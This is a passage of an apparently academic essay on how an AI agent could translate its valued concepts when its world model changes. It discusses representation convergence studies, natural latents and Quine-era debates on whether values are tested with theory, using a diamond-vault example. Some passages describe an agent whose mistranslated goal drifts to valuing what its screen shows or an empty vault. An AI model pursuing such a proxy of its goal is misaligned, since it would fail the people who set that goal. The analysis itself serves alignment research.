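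### Do networks' representations converge?

These methods could work only because the networks had arranged their embeddings in similar ways. Jha and colleagues take their success as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In the original version, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. If this is true, an agent's old and new models should resemble each other more as the agent improves, and translating between them should get easier.

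The best-known evidence compares networks for images with networks for text, and several papers from 2026 dispute it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this by shuffling the images and captions and measuring how much similarity remained.

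The correction lowered the correlation between one widely used measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But a measure of whether the networks agree on each item's nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances.

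Even the agreement about neighbours may hold only at a coarse level. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours that an image network and a text network found for the same item. The networks shared 13.5 per cent of these neighbours among 1,024 captioned images, but only 0.8 per cent among 15 million. A car may have the same nearest neighbour in both networks when the set contains only one other car, but in the large set the image network finds a car in the same pose, while the text network finds a caption about the same make. Agreement between networks for the same kind of data remained stable as the set grew.

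Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these papers disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. With a fixed number of neighbours, using a larger set means testing agreement at shorter distances, so some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues report is an effect of scale. Shi and colleagues also show that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, because it corrects the best score over all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that convergence on a common overall geometry remains an open question.

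Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights have more similar representations than trained ones. A shared architecture must therefore account for part of the similarity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that without a criterion for what a representation is about, we cannot tell convergence on reality from chance correlation.

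The disagreement matters for translation because the methods of Dar and of Goldstone and Rogosky compare degrees of similarity, so agreement about which things are neighbours is not enough. Text networks evidently agree well enough for these methods to work, but networks for different kinds of data may not. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to words without paired examples in many of their tests, but they also developed a way to select problems where a match was likely to succeed. Koepke and colleagues note that such results come from restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories. An agent that learned about diamonds only from text and then acquired a camera should therefore expect more trouble translating its concepts than one that replaced one text-based model with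 another.

### When the best translation is unique

The similarities between clusters do not always contain enough information to identify a single correct matching, although Dar's method relies on the conjecture that they do. If three concepts are all equally far apart, every way of matching them to three others fits equally well. Symmetry causes the same problem for de Blanc's method.

Suppose σ is a symmetry of the old model, meaning that it rearranges the states without changing any transition or observation probability. If φ is a best map, applying φ and then σ gives another map that is exactly as good, as long as the map back first undoes σ. The two maps assign the same utilities only if σ also leaves the utility function unchanged. So the best translation can determine what the agent values only if every symmetry of the old model leaves the utility function unchanged.

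The vault with one camera fails this condition. Suppose that the agent can only watch and that neither the diamond nor the wiring ever changes. The two compensating translations from before, the reversal and the exchange, still leave every prediction the same, and so does combining them:

| Translation of the old states | What an agent that valued the diamond now values |
|---|---|
| Leave everything as it was | The diamond |
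| Reverse the diamond and the wiring | An empty vault |
| Exchange the diamond and the wiring | Normal wiring |
| Exchange them and reverse both | Faulty wiring |

All four have a total divergence of zero. The agent's confidence in the wiring does not affect this, because de Blanc's total includes no probabilities for the states themselves.

A single action can break the tie if it empties the vault without touching the wiring. Under the translation that reverses both concepts, the old model would predict that this action puts a diamond in the vault. Under either translation that exchanges them, it would predict that the action changes the wiring. Both predictions contradict the new model, so only the correct translation still has a divergence of zero. An agent that can intervene can therefore rule out some compensating translations that an observer can't, provided it knows that the action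 is the same in both models.

Goldstone and Rogosky's results suggest that large models are less likely to be ambiguous, because each concept has more relations to distinguish it. But if the camera is the only link between the vault and everything else, and the agent has no way to act on the vault, the same four translations fit equally well however large the rest of the model is. Exact symmetry is probably rare in a realistic model, but near ties may be common. The choice between translations then depends on a slight difference in fit, even though the agent would value quite different things under each.

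## Concepts that can be translated without the rest of the theory

Some concepts may avoid such ties because the same information about them can be found in several places. For example, a thermometer in any corner of a room shows about the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that any other model that makes the same predictions about two such places and explains why they are related must contain the concept in some form, whatever else it contains. They accept Quine's point that theories can make the same predictions and differ completely in their internal structure. But they note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so something must have narrowed down its possible meanings before the babies heard it.

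If this theorem covers a valued concept, an agent can translate that concept into its new theory without translating the rest of its old one.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two things the agent can observe, such as the readings of two thermometers. Let C be a concept in the old model, and let M be a latent variable in the new model, or several taken together. The theorem depends on two conditions.

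M *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) P(X₂ | M).

If we roll a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help us predict the later ones. Once we know the bias, the early rolls no longer help, so the bias is a mediator.

C is *redundant* over X₁ and X₂ if we can work it out from either one alone, so that C = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which we can tell from any of several small patches.

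A natural latent is a latent variable that we can estimate from different parts of a system, and that makes those parts almost independent once we know its value. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are almost independent once we know the temperature.

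### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

If M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and C is redundant over them, then M determines C, meaning that each value of M allows only one value of C. Mediation means that once we know M, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Because C is redundant, we can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. If C could still take two values once we knew M, we could learn which one from X₁ and so rule out some values of X₂, which would contradict mediation.

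The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Write H(C | X₁) for the average uncertainty about C that remains after we see X₁, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin. Let e be the mediation error, which is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once we know M. Then

H(C | M) ≤ e + H(C | X₁) + H(C | X₂).

The paper gives a slightly looser version, with twice the larger of the last two terms. A reader commenting on the online post of *Natural Latents* points out that the two errors add.

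Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, records the side that came up more often as C, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The first batch determines C, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities. For these coins, the second batch gives little information about C.

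The paper's bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. If we add the two errors separately, the bound falls to 0.058, because the first batch leaves no uncertainty. Anyone who knows the bias can tell which side won, except when the coin is almost fair.

### When a translation is guaranteed

Suppose the old and new models give the same joint probabilities for X₁ and X₂, and that C mediates between X₁ and X₂ in the old model and M does so in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that C is a function of every such M if and only if C is a natural latent.

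One direction follows immediately from the previous result. If C is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it, including M.

The converse holds because the theorem assumes so little about the new model, which could use X₁ itself as its latent variable. X₁ is a legitimate mediator because, once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. The guarantee must hold for every possible M, including this one, so X₁ must determine C. The new model could equally use X₂, so X₂ must also determine C, and redundancy is these two requirements together.

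The theorem assumes that C mediates. Without that assumption, C could be a constant, which is trivially a function of everything and carries no information. For a valued concept, redundancy is what matters, because the argument in both directions uses only the redundancy of C and the mediation of M. For example, which side came up more often in a batch of coin flips is nearly redundant, but it does not mediate, because it does not show whether the coin is slightly or heavily biased.

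The proof also shows how to build the translation. For each value of M, the agent finds a reading of X₁ that the new model allows and applies the old function f₁ to it. Every allowed reading gives the same answer. De Blanc's agent, which aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, could use this method when someone replaces its classical physics with quantum physics. The agent would not have to find anything in the quantum model that corresponds to a classical atom.

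The theorem is the strongest reply to the holist so far. De Blanc's method translates all the states together, but the theorem holds even if the two models make different predictions about all other observations and none of their remaining latent variables correspond.

### What the two models still have to share

The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, to divide the world into those two observables, and to have latent variables that mediate between them. It also requires a joint distribution over both models' latent variables. Each requirement can reintroduce some of the surrounding theory.

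The division into observables is a problem even for temperature. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, X₁ and X₂ are the low-level states of two chunks of gas. An agent that has given up classical atoms no longer describes the chunks that way, so the two models would need something else in common, such as thermometer readings. But a thermometer reading reveals the temperature only if the thermometer works, and Duhem said the physiologist takes that assumption from physics. *Condensation and Relevance* similarly points out that the whole approach starts from agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to derive agreement about abstract concepts from that.

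Mediation is easier to arrange in the new model, because a model can include as many latent variables as are needed to explain why two observations are related. But M may then be a large part of the new theory. If the camera and the scale in the vault share a power supply, M has to include the power supply, and the translated concept may be a complicated function of all of M. An agent can still use this function to calculate utilities, but it has not found a single new concept to replace the old one.

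The need for a joint distribution is less obvious. The old model specifies how C relates to the observables, and the new model specifies how M does, but neither specifies how C relates to M. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell assumed that C and M are related only through the observables. An agent can always satisfy this assumption by replacing C with a random draw from the probabilities that the old model gives C after each observation. This is harmless if the observations determine C, but otherwise it replaces the diamond with a noisy guess based on the agent's instruments.

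The later version of the theorem does not need this assumption. Its redundancy condition is stricter, and the bound holds for every joint distribution that fits both models. Even so, any such distribution must preserve the old model's probabilities for C and the instruments, including those rejected in the new model.

Translation also requires shared background knowledge. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) describes a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink, asks for one of those, and gets what they expected. The post explains this by supposing that the customer and bartender have both found the same natural latent in the drinks around them. But it adds that simple natural latents mostly appear only after we take other knowledge into account, and that both parties must have this knowledge. It suggests that natural latents also organise most of this background knowledge, so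 the two could agree on it in the same way. If so, concepts are translated one at a time, in an order where each relies on the ones before it.

Condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, shows how much else may have to be translated along with a concept. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters that form two groups. The model has a latent variable for the centre of each cluster and a more general one for the centre of each group. When the fit is perfect, two models of the same points must agree on the centre of a cluster taken together with the more general variables above it. When the fit is imperfect, some of the information about a concept can leak into its neighbours, and the agent may then need a larger set of the other model's concepts to recover one of its own. Wentworth and Lorell's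 result about two natural latents is the special case in which there is only one latent variable, so the information has no neighbours to leak into.

### When the old model's predictions failed

When an agent replaces a model because some of its predictions were wrong, Wentworth and Lorell propose translating its concepts using the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly. Astronomers gave up Newton's theory partly because it got Mercury's orbit wrong, but it still predicts the path of a thrown stone extremely well. A concept that is natural over the behaviour of stones should therefore survive in relativity.

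Even when two models' predictions agree extremely well, the small remaining disagreement can cause enormous errors in the translation, whereas small errors in mediation or redundancy cause only small ones. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample involving a channel that carries a million bits, where X₁ is the message that goes in and X₂ is the message that comes out.

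- The first agent is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly. For this agent, the message itself is a natural latent, with a million bits of information.
- The second agent is almost certain that the output is random and has nothing to do with the input. For this agent, there is nothing to explain, so an empty latent variable is natural.
- Each agent gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

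The agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the measure de Blanc used to compare models. This means that about 50 bits of evidence, as much as fifty correct calls of a fair coin provide, would turn one agent's view into the other's. Both latent variables are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but one contains a million bits more than the other. An agent could therefore make a modest update and find that a concept it valued has no counterpart in its new model.

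One reader questions whether it is a fault for concepts to change with the theory. A short paper that reports a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists replace one theory of the brain with another, and the reader argues that their concepts ought to change when that happens. This is a reasonable account of good scientific concepts, but it does not help an agent decide what to value after the experiment.

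The post offers a partial repair. If each agent defines its latent variable by resampling, which means redrawing each observable at random given the others, then the difference between the two agents' latents has an upper limit that depends on how much their predictions differ. This limit grows with the number of observables, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. They also point to the version of the theorem in the story about the bar, which replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest computer programs that reproduce the data. In that version, two agents that compress the same recorded data do not need to have made the same predictions in advance. But it allows an error that grows with the logarithm of the data's complexity, and an error of even a few bits is too large to protect a yes-or-no concept such as "the diamond is in the vault".

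We can also learn only so much from the cases where two theories agree. For the agent that valued mass in a storage ring, the old concept is very nearly a function of either rest mass or relativistic mass at low speeds. The theorem cannot determine which function to use at 0.6 of the speed of light, because the old and new theories disagree at that speed.

### How much noise a natural latent can survive

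Two posts from 2026 examine how often the conditions can hold. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* compares them with older ideas in information theory. In its example, two people each look at one binary signal. The second signal is a copy of the first, except that with some probability a fair coin flip replaces it. The question is how much information both people can extract while being certain that they have written down the same thing.

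| Probability of replacement | Information both can extract with certainty | Information the signals carry about each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 0.1 | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

With any noise, every combination of the two signals is possible. A person who sees a 1 can't tell whether their partner sees a 0 or a 1, so the only rule that guarantees they agree is to write the same thing every time, whatever they see. Even slight noise therefore means that no exact natural latent can have any content, so the usefulness of natural latents depends on how good the approximate ones can be.

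*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* finds a trade-off between the two conditions. It measures redundancy errors slightly differently, by how much one observable adds to what the other already told us about the latent variable. For any latent variable L over any two observables,

sum of the redundancy errors = [information that X₁ and X₂ together carry about L] − [information that X₁ and X₂ carry about each other] + mediation error.

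A concept rich enough to explain everything two observations share usually contains more than that, and the excess appears as redundancy error. The post calculates the exact trade-off for observables with a joint normal distribution. If the concept L has to mediate exactly, each redundancy error approaches half a bit as the observables become nearly identical, and drops to zero only when they are identical. If we allow some error in both mediation and redundancy, the larger error is at least about a fifth of a bit for nearly identical observables.

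Estimating the bias of a coin shows where the half bit comes from. However many flips we have seen, a second batch of the same size halves the variance of our estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias. By contrast, the side that came up more often in the first batch loses only 0.058 bits, because it is not meant to capture everything that the batches share. An agent is therefore more likely to have a translatable goal if it values something coarse, such as whether a room is warm, than if it values an exact quantity.

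The March 2025 version of the theorem allowed concepts that include some randomness of their own. It required only that each observable give as much information about the latent variable as both do together, even if some uncertainty remains. The later version requires each observable to determine the latent variable, which gives a cleaner guarantee but seems to cover fewer cases. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a latent variable meets the looser condition, there is also one that meets the stricter condition, with errors larger by at most a constant factor.

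*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published in August 2025, presented a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell announced a new proof, which a computer had checked in the language Lean. The constant in that proof was 1,771. Contributors have since lowered it to 96, extended the result to any number of observables, and shown that the constant is at least 1.948.

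The size of the constant matters for a concept that contains only one bit. With a factor of 96, the stricter latent variable is guaranteed to have errors below one bit only if the errors of the looser one total less than about 0.01 bits. If the true factor is close to 2, as Lorell's numerical tests suggest, the guarantee would cover much noisier concepts.

### The vault with a camera and a scale

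We first apply the theorem to the vault's camera alone. Let X₁ be the picture at noon and X₂ the picture five minutes later, and suppose that neither the diamond nor the wiring changes in between. Both pictures then depend only on whether D and W have the same truth value, so whether they match is the exact natural latent over the pictures. An agent could translate this concept perfectly into any new model, but it amounts to whether the screen shows a diamond, which is the goal that leads to the webcam problem. The diamond itself is not natural over these pictures unless the wiring is almost certainly normal or almost certainly not.

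We need an observation that does not depend on the wiring, so we put a scale under the diamond. The scale is right 99 per cent of the time, its faults are independent of the camera's, and D has a prior probability of one half. The picture and the scale's reading are then independent given D, so D mediates exactly between them. We still have to check whether each of them determines D.

The picture is right with probability w, so it leaves h(w) bits of uncertainty about the diamond, where

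h(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w).

The scale leaves h(0.99), which is 0.08 bits. Suppose that the new model makes the same predictions about the two instruments and that its latent variable mediates exactly. The table shows how much uncertainty about D may remain for someone who knows everything about that latent variable:

| Probability of normal wiring (w) | Uncertainty the picture leaves | Bound in the paper's form | Bound from adding the two errors |
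|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.55 bits |

D contains only one bit, so a bound of 0.94 guarantees almost nothing. It allows the uncertainty of someone who is 64 per cent sure whether the diamond is there. The tighter bound of 0.55 corresponds to being about 87 per cent sure, and 0.16 to about 98 per cent.

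These are upper limits, and a particular new model may preserve the diamond much better. But no general guarantee at w = 0.9 can be much better than 0.55 bits, because the new model might use only the picture as its latent variable, which would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty. At w = 0.5 the picture and the scale are independent, so no latent variable is needed to explain them and the new model may omit the diamond.

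The concept of a diamond is the same in every row. Whether it counts as natural depends on w, the agent's opinion about the wiring, which is an auxiliary assumption. That opinion also affects whether the theorem applies. At w = 0.9 the agent expects the two instruments to disagree 10.8 per cent of the time, and at w = 0.99 only about 2 per cent. If the new model differs from the old one only in having a higher w, the two models make different predictions about the instruments.

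A defender can answer that the agent doesn't have to rely on one doubtful camera, since Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations together. Three cameras that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent faults, leave only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, compared with 0.47 for one. But if the same electrician wired all three in the same way, they always show the same picture, and the extra two add no information. The agent therefore needs some view about which faults are independent, which is also part of the surrounding theory, although a more modest part than knowing whether each camera works.

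Grouping does not help with things that leave few traces. A reader of *Natural Latents* objects that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. For example, someone may hope that a person who vanished ten years ago has had a happy life, but have no two observations that each reveal whether this is true.

The last row of the table shows a further problem. A camera that is wrong 90 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, because we can reverse what it shows. Entropy measures how much we know about D, and "the diamond is not in the vault" contains the same information as "the diamond is in the vault". The theorem guarantees that D is nearly a function of M, but not that the function gives the agent what it originally wanted.

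Suppose both instruments are 99 per cent reliable in the old model. In the new model, a saboteur reversed both long ago, so each is wrong 99 per cent of the time. Because the diamond has a probability of one half, the two models give the same probability to every pair of readings. The conditions of the theorem hold, with a bound of 0.16 bits. But the function it supplies pairs the old "diamond" with the new "no diamond", because those are the states in which both instruments usually report a diamond. This is the same kind of compensating translation as before, and an agent that used it would start to value an empty vault.

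Most people would say that the diamond is still the diamond and that the agent was wrong about its instruments. The theorem cannot represent this answer, because its joint distribution has to preserve the old model's assumption that a diamond usually makes the instruments report one, and the new model drops that assumption. The causal theory of reference gives the commonsense answer because it ties the word "diamond" to the stones rather than to the instrument readings.

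The reversal becomes harder to sustain as the agent adds observations on which both models agree. The saboteur would have to have reversed every camera, every scale, and the hand that reaches into the vault. Very few new theories would imply this for an object as easy to examine as a diamond. But if the agent can check a goal with only two or three instruments, the translation is only as reliable as the agent's old beliefs about those instruments.

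## Whether evaluative claims are tested along with the rest of the theory

A diamond is easy to examine because cameras, scales and hands all respond to it. No instrument responds to cruelty or injustice in the same way, but an agent could still have the goal of preventing them. To derive predictions from the claim that an act is cruel, the agent needs a theory that connects cruelty to observable things, and that theory may include the agent's other value judgements. Philosophers who accept holism about science disagree about whether experience can test value judgements too.

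### Valued concepts and evaluative concepts

"Diamond in the vault" is a valued concept because the agent's utility function refers to it, but the concept itself is descriptive. A thief, an insurer and someone who thinks diamonds are worthless can all agree about whether the vault contains one. An evaluative concept, by contrast, seems to include a judgement of its object. Philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick (Cline, 2015, *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*). Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate something without otherwise describing it. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", "honest" and "oppressive", seem to both evaluate and describe. A callous person, for example, is bad in a particular way, perhaps through indifference to other people's well-being.

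In *Neopragmatist epistemology for ethics and the sciences*, Müller (2020) argues that thick concepts get their meaning from the moral theories or world views they belong to. For example, people who do not share a certain Christian outlook cannot understand "chastity" as applied to the mother of Christ. If Müller is right, an agent that wants to prevent cruelty must translate part of its morality along with the concept.

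Cline instead adopts the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen's view. Suppose someone says that Madonna's stage show is lewd, and a friend answers that it isn't. The friend denies that the show has enough sexual display to count as lewd, but does not deny that lewd shows are bad. Someone else could say, without contradiction, that the show isn't bad in that way whether or not it is lewd. Väyrynen concludes that the badness is not part of what "lewd" means. Speakers convey it because they know they share an attitude. If "cruel" works the same way, cruelty is a descriptive concept that most people happen to disvalue, and the agent can treat it like the diamond. This solution does not work for "good" and "wrong", which have no descriptive meaning.

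### Quine's complaint about ethics

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, regretted the "methodological infirmity" of ethics compared with science. A scientific theory is connected to observation through the events it predicts, and a moral code through the acts that people observe. But observed events can contradict a prediction, whereas we can judge an act "only by our moral standards themselves". The owner of the vault can check the belief that the diamond is there by looking inside, but someone who believes that theft is wrong will judge any theft they watch by that same belief.

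Quine's account of where values come from helps explain this view. According to *Quine on Ethics* (Alican, 2021), Quine thought we are born liking some sensations and disliking others, and learn the rest of our likes and dislikes. If one kind of event regularly leads to another that we prize, we may come to prize the first for its own sake. Families and communities reward different things, so people grow up with different values, and perhaps no observation would show any of those values to be mistaken.

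### White's extension of holism

Morton White, who was Quine's colleague at Harvard, argued that a holist should let experience test moral beliefs together with factual ones. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, sets out White's main example. A woman who has had an abortion accepts three claims:

- Nobody ought to take a human being's life.
- She took the life of a fetus in her womb.
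- Every living fetus in the womb is a human being.

In White's example, a moral principle and some factual claims together imply that a woman did something that ought not to be done, but she feels that she did nothing wrong. White compares her to a scientist who expects litmus paper to look red and sees green. The scientist can give up one of the beliefs behind the prediction, dismiss how the paper looked or, in principle, change a law of logic. The woman can likewise give up the moral principle, a factual claim or a law of logic. White also allows that she may have stronger reasons to keep the conclusion and dismiss her feeling.

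Quine could answer that a prediction depends only on a cluster of claims, and that moral beliefs do not belong to any cluster that predicts an observation. Müller gives an example of one that does:

- Our gardener never does anything morally wrong.
- Killing a human being is always morally wrong.
- Therefore, the gardener has not killed the cook.

If we see the gardener kill the cook, we must give up one of the two moral premises. The word "wrong" does not appear in the conclusion, just as "electron" does not appear in a physicist's prediction of a visible trail in a cloud chamber. So the prediction thesis also applies to moral claims, because several of them together can imply something that none implies alone.

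### Whether there are moral observation sentences

Quine replied to White in 1986 that ethics would also need observation sentences of its own, on which everyone agrees when they see the same thing. He considered "That's outrageous", said of someone beating a disabled person. Even if every witness would agree in this case, people also call acts outrageous because of information that other witnesses lack. For example, people who see a man wheeling a bicycle out of a yard may not know whether he is stealing it or owns it. Judging whether it's raining rarely requires such information. Quine added that the same scene reliably produces the same sensations in different people, but not the same emotions.

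White answered that Quine himself thought sentences could be more or less observational. If a sentence counts as observational when most speakers agree on it, "That's outrageous" can count. Even "That's green" can depend on information that others lack, as when a scientist says it after reading a wavelength from an instrument.

Owen Flanagan suggested that "cruel" is a better candidate because it is less general than "outrageous". Jay Campbell objected that judgements of cruelty also vary with what speakers know. Sinclair thinks this objection is too strong, since Quine later accepted that all observation sentences depend on theory to some extent. Sinclair proposes "That's bad", which a child can begin to learn from the situations in which parents say it. Sinclair rejects White's approach of basing such sentences on feelings of obligation, because those feelings depend on too many other beliefs.

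Sinclair's candidate may secure agreement, but it makes translation harder. Suppose parents in one community say a word when someone fights a duel, and parents in another say it when someone refuses to fight one. Quine translates an observation sentence by finding one that people accept in the same circumstances. By this method, the word means "that's a duel" in the first community and "that's a refusal" in the second, so the communities do not disagree. Most of us would say that both words mean "bad" and that the communities disagree about duels. The translation misses this disagreement because it preserves what prompts the word but not the evaluation it expresses.

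### Harman's burning cat

In the chapter *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman imagines turning a corner and seeing some young people pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts that observation always depends on theory, so the difference between ethics and science must be something other than this dependence.

Harman compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We need the proton to explain why the physicist observed this. To explain your judgement, we seem to need only your moral sensibility and your beliefs about what the young people were doing. You would apparently have made the same judgement whether or not the act was wrong. Harman is not a moral sceptic, but Cline notes that he answers the challenge by identifying moral properties with descriptive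 ones that do explain things.

Viggiano (2007), in *Moral Explanations and Ethical Naturalism*, develops the argument by asking what makes something a test. Suppose we want to test the principle that a certain gas emits protons under certain conditions. A physicist who already believes a more general principle could conclude that there are protons just by noticing that the conditions hold, but this would only compare the principle with another of the physicist's beliefs. A vapour trail is a real test because protons cause it and it is distinct from the conditions. When we judge that burning the cat is wrong, our evidence is that it is torture, which is what makes the act wrong rather than an effect of its wrongness.

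This version of Quine's complaint allows for holism, because the physicist also needs the auxiliary assumption that protons cause vapour trails. Viggiano thinks defenders of moral facts can meet the challenge, but only by showing that moral facts help explain what we observe.

### Sturgeon's answer

Nicholas Sturgeon tried to show that evaluative claims are tested along with the rest of the theory. He pointed out that a moral principle has no observable implications by itself, but neither does a scientific one. He also proposed a test of relevance, on which a claim is irrelevant to explaining a fact only if the fact would have occurred even if the claim had been false. In Gilbert Harman's example, you see young people set fire to a cat and judge that the act is wrong. For the act not to have been wrong, they would have had to do something different, such as wash the cat. You would then not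 have judged it wrong, so your judgement depends on whether the act was wrong.

Sturgeon similarly argues that Hitler would not have acted as he did if he had not been morally depraved. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), this relies on the auxiliary assumption that only a depraved person would order the extermination of millions and start a world war. Sturgeon admits that if our moral assumptions were wildly mistaken, we might still call Hitler depraved. But he says a physicist with a wildly mistaken theory might also still report protons.

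Another of Sturgeon's examples is Woodworth, who arranged his own conveniences when he should have been organising a search for missing people. Sturgeon's explanation is that he was "no damn good". We can turn this into a prediction:

- Woodworth is a bad person.
- Bad people usually put their own comfort before other people's lives.
- Therefore, Woodworth will probably neglect the search.

The argument needs its moral premise, because the second premise alone predicts nothing about Woodworth. But we could replace both premises with the descriptive claim that Woodworth is selfish. Suppose that a selfish person neglects the search with probability 0.9 and an unselfish one with probability 0.1, whatever else is true of their characters. How much "Woodworth is bad" predicts then depends on how likely bad people are to be selfish, compared with everyone else. That depends largely on what the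 agent thinks of selfishness:

| Agent's view of selfishness | P(selfish \| bad) | P(selfish \| not bad) | P(neglect \| bad) | P(neglect \| not bad) | Difference badness makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | +0.56 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| A virtue | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.74 | −0.56 |

The agent's opinion of selfishness plays the same role here as its opinion of the wiring did in the vault example, so the surrounding theory that gives "bad" its predictive content includes the agent's other value judgements. Once the agent knows whether Woodworth is selfish, learning that he is bad does not change the prediction.

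Sturgeon would reject this separation. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he says that Hitler's beliefs and desires made him depraved, so we cannot treat the depravity as something extra. Sturgeon and his allies also point out that a similar argument would rule out psychological explanations. If we knew everything about someone's brain, learning that they were in pain might not improve our predictions, but pain still explains behaviour. The concept of pain is useful because many different brain states count as pain and have similar effects.

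Cline replies that goodness and badness do not support such useful generalisations. Mother Teresa's selfless charity explains her Nobel Prize much better than her goodness does, since there are many ways of being good and few of them lead to prizes. Explanations that use thick concepts are more convincing, such as the explanation that racial oppression caused protest and instability in apartheid South Africa. But someone who approved of the oppression could give the same explanation, which suggests that its explanatory power comes from the description rather than the evaluation.

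### If a failed prediction can change a value

The Woodworth example can also show a value changing in response to a fact, as White's view allows. Suppose the agent is certain that Woodworth is not a bad person. It is 90 per cent sure that selfishness is a vice and thinks that otherwise it is a virtue. It then sees Woodworth neglect the search. This has a probability of 0.18 if selfishness is a vice and 0.74 if it is a virtue, so the probability that it is a vice falls to

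(0.9 × 0.18) / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.74) = 0.69.

If White is right, an agent that changes its theory after a failed prediction should not assume that all its old values must survive. De Blanc's method carries the old utility function over to the new model and changes only the description of the states, so it could preserve a value that the failed prediction gave the agent reason to revise.

However, the agent revised its view of selfishness only because it was certain about Woodworth. If it had thought him equally likely to be bad or not, the neglected search would have had a probability of 0.46 on either view of selfishness, and the agent would have learned nothing about which was correct. A physicist who doubts a cloud chamber can test it on particles from a known source, but the agent can check its opinion of Woodworth's character only by using more value judgements. White is therefore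 right that observations can give reason to revise values, but this does not give ethics the independent check that Quine found missing.

White's view also allows an agent to change its factual beliefs to fit its values. Müller accepts that our moral confidence in the gardener could outweigh a detective's evidence. That confidence is reasonable if we have watched the gardener behave well for years. But it would be wishful thinking for the owner of the vault to reject a picture of an empty vault because the diamond ought to be there. An agent that revises its factual beliefs and values together needs some way to tell these cases apart.

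The woman in White's example has a better reason to reconsider a premise that looks factual. Whether a fetus counts as a human being is partly a question of where to draw a concept's boundary, like whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. When a new model raises such a question, the agent could choose the answer that best fits its other value judgements. It can't use predictive content to choose, because the old concept yielded no predictions about cases that nobody had distinguished.

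### If evaluative concepts predict too little

If Quine is right, a thin concept such as "bad" has hardly any predictive content of its own. Its predictions about Woodworth come from selfishness, and its other predictions come from cruelty, dishonesty and so on. If the agent searched its new model for a condition with the same predictive content, it would find some mixture of these traits. It would then disvalue the traits themselves, and could no longer decide that a selfish act was justified.

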